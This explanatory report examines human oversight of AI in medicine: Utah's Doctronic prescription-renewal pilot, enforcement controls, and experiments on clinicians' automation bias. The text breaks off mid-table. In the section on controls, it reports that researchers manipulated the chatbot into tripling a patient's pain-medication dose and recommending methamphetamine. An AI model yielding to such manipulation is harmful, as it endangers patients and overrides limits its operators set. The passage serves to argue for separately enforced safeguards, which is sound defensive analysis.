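At A1, the software alerts the doctor that the prescription is due and suggests renewing it. She opens the chart, notices the date of the blood test, and orders a new test and 30 days of the drug. She may also ask about painkillers. Nothing reaches the pharmacy until she writes an order.

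At A2, the software has already filled in the drug, dose, 90-day supply and pharmacy. The doctor can make the same changes, but she now has to alter a finished order, and on a busy day she may not notice the date of the test. Her approval covers only this order for this man. If he asks for a higher dose next week, the software needs a new approval.

At A3, no doctor reviews requests that meet a rule the clinic has approved: renew unchanged for up to 90 days if the patient had a normal potassium result and acceptable blood pressure within the past 12 months and reports no new medicines. The software finds that the man's potassium test is too old and passes his request to a doctor. Here the rule does better than a hurried doctor at A2. If the test were 11 months old, catching his ibuprofen use would depend on whether the software asked about medicines bought without a prescription and whether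 he remembered to mention it.

The people who wrote the rule made the decision for him and every patient like him. If they had left out the date of the blood test, the same mistake would recur with each patient until someone noticed. Hurried doctors also make mistakes, but they tend to miss different things on different days.

### Utah's pilot with Doctronic

Utah is testing this kind of delegation. In January 2026 a health technology company called Doctronic began renewing patients' prescriptions there through a chatbot, under a temporary agreement that relaxes certain rules for one product while the state supervises it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient confirms that she lives in Utah, chooses from about 190 medicines, answers some questions and pays $4. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the software looks for a valid prescription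 in a national pharmacy database and either sends the renewal to a local pharmacy or transfers the patient to a doctor.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, sets out the limits on Doctronic's software. The software may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. It may not issue new prescriptions, handle controlled or addictive substances, or change a treatment plan. TownLift (2026), citing Politico, reports that the list of drugs it can renew also excludes pain drugs, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injectables.

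Review loosens in three stages. Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before a prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the software handles requests without physician review and refers them to a clinician only when its own rules require it. On the five-level scale, the first stage is A2 and the other two are A3. The second-stage checks may reveal a pattern of errors, but they would not count as meaningful review under Utah's draft law because they come after the prescription has gone out.

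Even if the 250 requests in the first stage produced no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about one in 80, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no serious errors in 250 requests is (1 − *p*)^250, which is still about 5% when *p* is 1.2%. After 1,250 requests without a serious error, the upper limit falls to about one in 400. Both limits assume that the reviewing doctors notice every error.

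Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. For every 1,000 requests, that is 720 recommended renewals, about 65 of which a doctor disagreed with. Without a doctor, those 65 would have gone to the pharmacy unless another safeguard caught them. The company has publicly reported a 97% agreement rate, and Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) quotes an earlier figure of more than 99% from the state's commerce department. These results are hard to interpret because the figures may use different periods or definitions, and because Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing in the five-month data.

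Disputed renewals are not necessarily dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic's analyses rated the disputed cases as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Later data are less reassuring. Nonalgorithmic, using figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained, reports 2,317 requests from January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Thirteen of the reviewed renewals raised safety concerns, and in each of them both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If the physicians reviewed every completed renewal, that is at least 2% of the total. The company says there were no adverse events. The state has since begun its own review of the figures with ten volunteer clinicians.

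Agreement between the software and a doctor is also little evidence about facts that neither had. Researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. If that is how the service works, the man with the 14-month-old blood test might well get his 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the advantages of access to health records with the information that clinicians across the country routinely have when they renew a drug. The comparison is fair, since a busy doctor may also sign without opening the chart, but a doctor who feels uneasy can open it.

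Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) disputes that renewals are routine, arguing that they often require individual judgement about overdue tests, side effects and newly added drugs. Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked in the spring for a halt to the programme. The board had learned of the programme from the news, and none of the five AI specialists who oversee it is a doctor. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, however, Michelle Mello of Stanford considers most of the drugs low risk and worries more about scope creep, in which one approved use quickly leads to much broader ones.

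In July, doctors were still reviewing every order, and the company expected to move to full automation soon. By the end of September, at most one group of medicines could have reached that stage, because each group must pass 1,250 requests before the software works alone and there had been only 2,317 requests in total. If only completed renewals count toward the 1,250, no group could have. The pilot was still running under its agreement at the start of December.

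The state has widened the programme. It approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric drugs, and in October it authorised AI to issue first-time acne prescriptions, though KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) notes that doctors must review every case. Doctronic's software may not issue new prescriptions, so Mello's worry has some basis, although the doctors' review keeps the acne prescriptions at A2. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that outside evaluators will take part in the new round, which could answer the complaint that Doctronic's doctors checked Doctronic's software.

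### Controls on a single action

A written limit works only if software enforces it at the moment of action. The table lists six ways to enforce limits, and its last column refers to actions that an AI system starts. Hospitals have long used dose limits and double checks on orders that people write, but that experience may only partly apply to actions started by AI.

| Control | In a prescription renewal | Standing in patient care |
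|---|---|---|
| Permission list | The software can renew only the listed drugs | In use in Utah, with no comparison group |
| Dose and volume limits | Same dose, at most 90 days, a cap on renewals per day | Utah limits dose and supply; no results for a daily cap |
| Approval tied to the exact order | A change in the order or in key patient data cancels the approval | Utah's first stage uses case-by-case approval; automatic cancellation is an idea without a reported trial |
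| Second approver | Another clinician must also agree | Proposal for high-risk decisions; in Utah, pairs of doctors assessed renewals for the evaluation |
| Delay | The order waits before release | Proposal |
| Reversal | The software or a person cancels the order at the pharmacy | Proposal; no results from Utah |

A list of permitted actions is safer when a separate program enforces it than when it is only written into a chatbot's instructions. Developers can tell a chatbot to "never prescribe opioids", but a determined user may persuade it to ignore that instruction. A separate program compares each requested action with the list and refuses any that isn't on it, regardless of what was said in the conversation. Early in 2026, according to Axios, security researchers tricked the system behind Utah's service into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine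 as a treatment. The state replied that hard stops prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances and that the guardrails make harm to typical users unlikely. Both accounts can be true if a separate program blocks the order after the chatbot has been tricked. However, that program would not prevent a drug that is on the list from being renewed wrongly.

Volume limits reduce the number of patients affected by an error that repeats. Suppose an update makes the software read potassium results from the wrong column, and the service handles 400 renewals of lisinopril a day. If the software stops after 50 renewals until someone has checked a sample, the fault reaches 50 patients on the first day instead of 400. The other 350 wait somewhat longer for their renewals.

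Software can tie a doctor's approval to the exact order and the data she relied on, so that the approval lapses if either changes before release. When she approves, the software computes a short code from the patient's identity, the drug, the dose, the quantity and those data, and it computes the code again just before release. If she approves the lisinopril at 9:00 and a dangerously high potassium result arrives at 9:40, the codes no longer match at 10:00, and the order returns to her. European Union rules for electronic payments apply the same principle by making the code that a customer confirms valid for only one amount and one payee. In medicine the hard part is choosing which data to include. If every new blood pressure reading cancelled an approval, doctors would have to keep approving the same orders and would probably stop reading them, so a hospital has to decide, drug by drug,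 which changes matter.

Pan and colleagues would reserve second review for decisions that are severe, irreversible, urgent, uncertain, contested or equity-sensitive, such as chemotherapy dosing. A second approver adds most by looking at the patient's data before seeing the draft, because two people who read the same incomplete summary are likely to miss the same thing. How often even one approver notices an error is a separate empirical question.

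A delay gives people time to intervene but does not require anyone to review the order. An order that goes out after 15 minutes unless a doctor objects is still at A3 and, under the express terms of Utah's draft law, does not count as reviewed. Delay also does harm when treatment is urgent. Pan and colleagues therefore restrict compulsory pauses to high-risk decisions. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) similarly proposes deliberate friction only at high-risk steps, with the AI preparing low-risk work for a clinician to review.

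How much an AI may do should depend partly on what people can undo. *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to robots that touch patients. It treats good performance as necessary, but also bases a robot's permitted authority on whether staff can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or compensate for it clinically, and on how far the consequences can spread. If a machine that turns patients in bed fails these tests, the hospital should restrict it, have it redesigned or refuse to allow it.

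The same tests apply to the man's lisinopril. A pharmacist can cancel the order until the man collects the tablets. After that, someone has to notice the problem and phone him, and high potassium often causes no symptoms until it is dangerous. A 30-day supply would limit the damage better than a 90-day one. Refusing the renewal is also risky, because if no doctor is free to take over the request, he runs out of tablets and his blood pressure rises.

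## How often reviewers catch AI errors

Utah's pilot began with a doctor checking every renewal. Any scheme in which a person approves a prepared order relies on the same kind of check, and the check's value depends on how often the reviewer notices errors. Several experiments have measured this by giving clinicians AI suggestions the researchers knew were false. In most of them, the clinicians let a large share of the errors through.

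Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces the idea to 1997 work by Parasuraman and Riley and distinguishes errors of commission from errors of omission. A doctor makes an error of commission by ordering an unnecessary antibiotic because of a red card, and an error of omission by overlooking sepsis because no card appeared.

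### Radiologists and false suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table combines the accuracy figures with the group sizes in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

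| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions did not come from a real AI system. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the ratings had no consequences for patients. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers also did not test the radiologists without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway, so the false suggestions may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. They probably explain much of it, since accuracy among the less experienced radiologists fell by more than half.

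*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI, using scans on which the software had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when they saw the false mark. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both conditions. Each group contributed only 30 readings per condition, so the study can't establish that experts are immune to automation bias, and the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were clearly susceptible to it.

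AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many such cancers, but its comparison with unaided reading makes it more informative about errors of omission than a count of missed cancers would be.

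### Training and experience of outcomes

Teaching doctors about the weaknesses of AI might help them catch its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and their usual reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

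Physicians who received flawed recommendations in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only error-free ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the unadjusted gap on the other three was about 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

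The trial shows that a course of this length does not make doctors reliable at rejecting bad recommendations, even when they are free to ignore them. It can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. The comparison group also received good advice rather than no advice, so part of the gap may come from the other physicians missing the benefit of good advice, rather than from harm caused by the errors.

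Doctors in practice can also catch AI errors by seeing what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would use such evidence. They asked participants recruited online to treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI system falsely labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half barely sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

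In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, regardless of their label. The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, giving average ratings of 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients and 51 for the rest, when the correct answer was 50 for both groups. The false label led physicians to withhold a drug that would have helped patients in the second group and to overestimate its effectiveness in the first.

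In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct rating was zero. The physicians rated it 67.6 for the highly sensitive patients and 47.2 for the others. They had treated 78% of the highly sensitive group, which left only six or seven untreated patients for comparison. In the other group they had treated 37%, or about 11 patients, and could have seen that the roughly 19 untreated patients recovered equally often.

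The physicians may have been sensible to defer to the labels at first. They knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the system had been tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that some participants may therefore have followed it as they would follow a protocol. These reasons justify the treatment decisions better than the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiment is also very artificial, with one drug, two options and no medical history.

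The problem may not be specific to AI. An earlier version of the experiment with internet users did not explicitly attribute the labels to AI, and it had similar results. Sánchez cites another experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to AI or to a human expert. Wrong advice from a confident senior colleague might therefore cause much the same problem, although a colleague would advise on far fewer patients.

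### An AI system that gradually fails

The experiments described so far planted errors at a fixed rate. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) made the AI less accurate as the experiment went on. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI system with a stated accuracy of 96%. The system was actually right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, which gave participants another sign that the system was malfunctioning.

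Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and the accuracy of these unaided answers did not decline significantly. From the second block onwards, participants did worse with the AI than they would have alone. Committing to an answer first did not protect them (the next section discusses this and other remedies).

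Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Yet participants were 58% accurate in the last block, where every AI answer was wrong, so they rejected the AI's answer more often than they accepted it. Many must have overruled it repeatedly without concluding that it had failed. Those who classified first also became less confident in their initial judgements as the AI got worse, although those judgements stayed as accurate.

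More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and nearly half of all participants had no professional experience. Experience made no difference to the results, but a sample of 48 might not reveal a modest effect. The participants could not examine a patient or read a chart, as doctors normally can. Real systems also rarely go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. A slower decline would give staff more time to notice the problem, but they would see fewer errors each day. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and suppliers may be better able than physicians to detect such failures.

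### Drafts of messages to patients

A reviewer of a written draft has to look for what it omits as well as what it gets wrong. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one reply misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

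In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four of them. Depending on the error, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the draft unchanged. Roughly a quarter of the time, a physician edited the draft but left the error in, so an edit does not show that the physician checked the medical content.

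Nine in ten of the physicians said the drafts were trustworthy. This was understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. The researchers suspect that the good drafts made the physicians less vigilant about the bad ones. All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have missed the child's ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves.

### What planted errors can show about practice

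Researchers who plant an error know the right answer and can vary what the reviewer sees, so they can show that a wrong output causes some wrong decisions. Hospital records can rarely show this. However, a hospital can't apply the miss rates from these experiments to its own staff. The physicians faced errors in 22% of message drafts, 30% of mammograms and, in the group shown flawed AI output, half of the written cases. Reviewers who see errors this often may become suspicious, while those who see one a month may stop looking. Doctors in practice may also catch more errors because they know their patients, can order another test and have to live with the consequences.

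The rate at which reviewers repeat an AI's errors can also overstate automation bias if it isn't compared with unaided work. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, ran 260 consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if the AI ran unseen in the background. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and many of the shared errors evidently came from cases that were difficult for everyone.

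Clinicians also differ in how much they rely on AI. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) found that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, and contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice. *From model failure to system harm* describes a larger randomised study of 457 clinicians, in which systematically biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. This drop is serious, but much smaller than the one among the 27 radiologists.

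Most of these tasks end with a classification, but in practice someone must then decide what to do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) measured both steps among trainee radiologists. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, trainees who still classified the image correctly changed their management plan to fit the estimate in 19.4% of cases. These cases would have counted as successful reviews if the experiment had measured only classification.

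A few studies track AI errors that researchers did not plant, and reviewers do better in some of them. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked on that draft removed it, and the least experienced did not. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Invented details like the splint are easier to notice when a doctor has just seen the patient than when a doctor is approving a reply to a stranger's message and has much less to compare it with.

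The same review warns that omissions may be harder to find. However, the audit of discharge notes found six omissions in the drafts, and when physicians wrote notes for those six patients by hand, they left out the same item 58% of the time. The missing details may not have seemed important to them.

Figures from everyday use are hard to interpret because they usually come from the reviewers themselves. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers a two-month pilot in which 31 physicians used software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. They evaluated 356 of 7,545 notes. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, which summarises the results, reports hallucinations in 11.5% of these notes and errors that could be serious if left uncorrected in 5.3%. A hospital most needs to know what share of errors physicians miss, but that can't be calculated from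 these figures because they include only the errors physicians found.

### The arithmetic of review

Reviewers sometimes replace a correct output with a wrong one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, accordingly asks oversight to reduce the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those of the AI. A short formula combines the two. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the chance that a reviewer corrects an error, and *f* the chance that a reviewer spoils a correct output. After review,

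final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term covers AI errors that the reviewer leaves in place, and the second covers errors that the reviewer introduces. Suppose that reviewers correct 40% of AI errors and introduce errors into 3% of correct outputs. These figures are made up for illustration.

| AI error rate | AI errors in 1,000 outputs | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Final error rate |
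|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 29.4 | 4.14% |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 5.85% |
| 7% | 70 | 28 | 27.9 | 6.99% |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 24 | 14.4% |

The same reviewers lower a 20% error rate to 14.4% but raise a 5% rate to 5.85%, because a more accurate system produces fewer errors for them to correct and more correct outputs that they might wrongly change. Review lowers the error rate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce (*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*), which means *e* must be greater than *f*/(*d* + *f*). With the illustrative figures, this threshold is just under 7%. If reviewers caught only 20% of errors, it would rise to about 13%.

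In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms from 220 women after either a commercial AI system or another radiologist had marked them. Counting each breast separately for each reviewer gives 1,760 readings, and the initial reading was wrong in 446 (25.3%). The reviewers corrected 213 of these errors (48%) but made 68 of the 1,314 correct readings wrong (5%), which lowered the error rate to 17.1%. At those rates, review would add more errors than it removed if the initial reader were wrong less than about 10% of the time.

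These reviewers did not defer to the AI. After a comparable initial reading, their odds of reaching the right answer were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI as when it came from a colleague, and disclosing the source increased corrections further. Other results imply that reviewers spoil correct AI answers more often than the 3% in the table. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, participants were wrong in 18.6% of cases and the AI in 10%. Even if participants corrected none of the AI's errors, they must have rejected at least 9.5% of its correct answers.

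The formula gives a threshold of 28% for the very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, because they gave a wrong rating in 17.7% of cases where the AI's suggestion was right. For the inexperienced radiologists, the threshold is about 50%. These figures do not show that breast-screening software needs no radiologist, because BI-RADS has several adjacent categories and a rating can be wrong without changing much for the patient.

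The formula's main weakness is that it treats every error as equally bad. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, the reviewers found 20 cancers that the initial reader had missed but dismissed 13 that the reader had found, for a net gain of seven. They also removed 193 false alarms and added 55, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement. A hospital that cares mostly about missed cancers would judge the review less favourably than the overall error rate suggests.

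Severity can also favour review. Suppose each AI error in the 5% row would do ten times as much harm as each error that reviewers introduce. Correcting 20 AI errors would then prevent about seven times as much harm as the 28.5 spoiled outputs cause, even though total errors rise. This is a reason to keep a physician's check on chemotherapy doses even when the software is very accurate, and perhaps to drop the check for appointment reminders.

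The values of *d* and *f* also change when *e* changes. A reviewer who rarely sees errors may correct a smaller share of them, as Biro and colleagues suspect, but may also interfere less with correct outputs. A hospital therefore can't measure its reviewers on a poor system and assume that the results hold after an upgrade. It also needs to know how often its reviewers are right when they disagree with the software. Doctronic's physicians disagreed with 9% of the recommended renewals, but that figure doesn't show how many disagreements were corrections and how many would have left a patient without a suitable drug. The override rates of insurers' reviewers are ambiguous in the same way.

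### Better than the AI, or no worse than the person

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The first requires the person and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the second requires them to do no worse than the person would have done unaided. In the last three blocks of the heart-sound experiment, participants met the first standard but not the second, because they did better than the failing AI but worse than they would have done without it. A hospital could meet the first standard simply by buying a bad system, and it could meet the second while wasting most of the accuracy of a good one.

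The right comparison depends on what the hospital is deciding. If it is adding AI to existing care, the natural benchmark is unaided clinicians, because patients should at least not be worse off than before. If the AI could safely do a task alone and the hospital is deciding whether to keep paying a doctor to check it, the doctor's checks have to improve on the AI's results.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) set out both comparisons formally in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* If the person and the AI always keep a judgement they share, the result depends only on the cases where they differ. The pair beats the AI only if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling it. It beats the unaided person only if the AI changes the person's mind for the better more often than for the worse. A reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the software can add nothing,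 however skilled. The doctor with the 80 orders could have added the information in the nurse's note.

Campagner and colleagues also analysed seven clinical case studies and describe a "dominance trap", in which people stop correcting an AI system that is much more accurate than they are. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern outside medicine, on questions where the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's answer was right, but brought no significant gain when it was wrong, and those are the errors a reviewer is mainly there to catch.

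Most experiments find that AI helps people. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI in many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The team's earlier analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI.

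These averages combine studies with very different results. For the newer analysis, AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers made only small checks. Some of the shortfall may also be statistical, because picking the higher of two performers' scores in a small experiment tends to pick a lucky one. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

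Studies of doctors using AI have had mixed results. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have gained so little from it because they could not tell when it was right, but the trial did not test this. In simulated consultations run by Cusacovich and colleagues, AI raised the share of cases with the correct diagnosis among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%. The doctors in both conditions had no other reference sources, so the benefit would probably be smaller in a clinic.

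The best evidence of benefit comes from detection tasks with real patients. Sánchez reports that in a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, AI assistance raised the share in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 105,000 women, readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Sánchez offers a possible explanation for the difference between detection and diagnosis: a doctor can check a spot marked on an image by looking there, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation.

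Some radiologists in the MASAI trial presumably overlooked cancers because the software had not marked them. Detection still rose with those misses counted, so AI assistance can add more detections than automation bias removes. But the trial compared AI-supported reading with standard reading and had no AI-only group, so its results can't show how many of the cancers the software would have found without the radiologists, or how many of its errors they corrected.

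## Ways to organise review so that errors are caught

The same radiologist may catch an AI error or miss it depending on when the software's answer appears, what comes with it and how many other images are waiting. Hospitals can change all three. Researchers have tried several arrangements, mostly on written cases. The strongest evidence comes from breast screening, where software determines how many radiologists read each image.

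### Judging before the AI's answer appears

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a person's quick, intuitive response and makes them reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. With AI, the simplest version hides the output until the reviewer has committed to an answer. With this step, the doctor with the 80 orders would have had to choose the man's drugs herself before seeing the draft. She would probably have opened his chart first and might have found the nurse's note there.

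Experiments on how well this works have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that forcing reduces automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. It also cites a study of 373 people who assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, where three forcing designs failed to reduce bias, particularly among participants less inclined to effortful thinking. Schlicker and colleagues found no protection in their heart-sound experiment either. However, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that trainee teachers who worked out their own response first were less easily misled.

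One possible reason for the mixed record is that people hold on to their first answer, which helps when the AI is wrong and hurts when it is right. The experiment with teachers raised this possibility but did not measure the effect. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped if they saw them afterwards. Forcing reviewers to answer first may therefore make them correct more of the AI's errors but also reject more of its good answers.

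The versions that most reduce overreliance are often the ones users find frustrating or cumbersome. They also take time, and a doctor who must write an order before seeing the draft gains almost nothing from the drafting software. The method therefore suits a chemotherapy dose better than a queue of routine blood tests. It may also reduce patients' aversion to diagnostic AI. In one vignette experiment in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion disappeared when the physician looked at the AI's output only after making an independent assessment.

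The AI can also anchor on the clinician. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when it answered independently and 48% of the time when it answered after seeing them. Some of that agreement is the AI repeating the clinician's view, so it is weaker confirmation than it appears. Hospitals can easily avoid this by having the software finish its answer before it receives the clinician's.

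### Warning lights

A warning signal prompts reviewers to make extra effort only on the outputs that seem to need it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one in a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI. Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations. The design resembles the group's earlier trial.

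For the treatment group, a line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Beside each recommendation, a traffic light and a number showed three AI models' confidence in it. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and the light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models were 100% confident.

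Suppose ChatGPT's test accuracy is 85%. If the three models rate a recommendation at 90%, 80% and 70%, the average is 80% and the light is red. If they rate it at 95%, 92% and 89%, the average is 92% and the light is orange.

Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of the gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. That would be a large effect for something that takes physicians so little effort, though the confidence interval also includes very small effects. The physicians saw both additions together, so the trial can't be used to tell whether the accuracy figure contributed.

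The result would carry over to a hospital only if the light turned red for the errors that matter. GPT-5.1 produced the recommendations and was also one of the three judges. Errors that researchers plant may be easier for other models to notice than errors the models would make themselves. Three more models reading the same medication list and laboratory results would not have saved the man with the blood thinner, and a reassuring light beside his order might have made the doctor sign even faster.

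### Explanations a reviewer can check

An explanation of how the software reached its answer might help a reviewer spot a flaw, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's work took less effort than doing the task alone.

Spitzer and colleagues tested whether the format of AI output affects radiologists' diagnoses. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked for a diagnosis in free text. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats, with the model's own errors left in.

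| What radiologists saw | AI's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI | Followed a correct AI diagnosis | Followed a wrong AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
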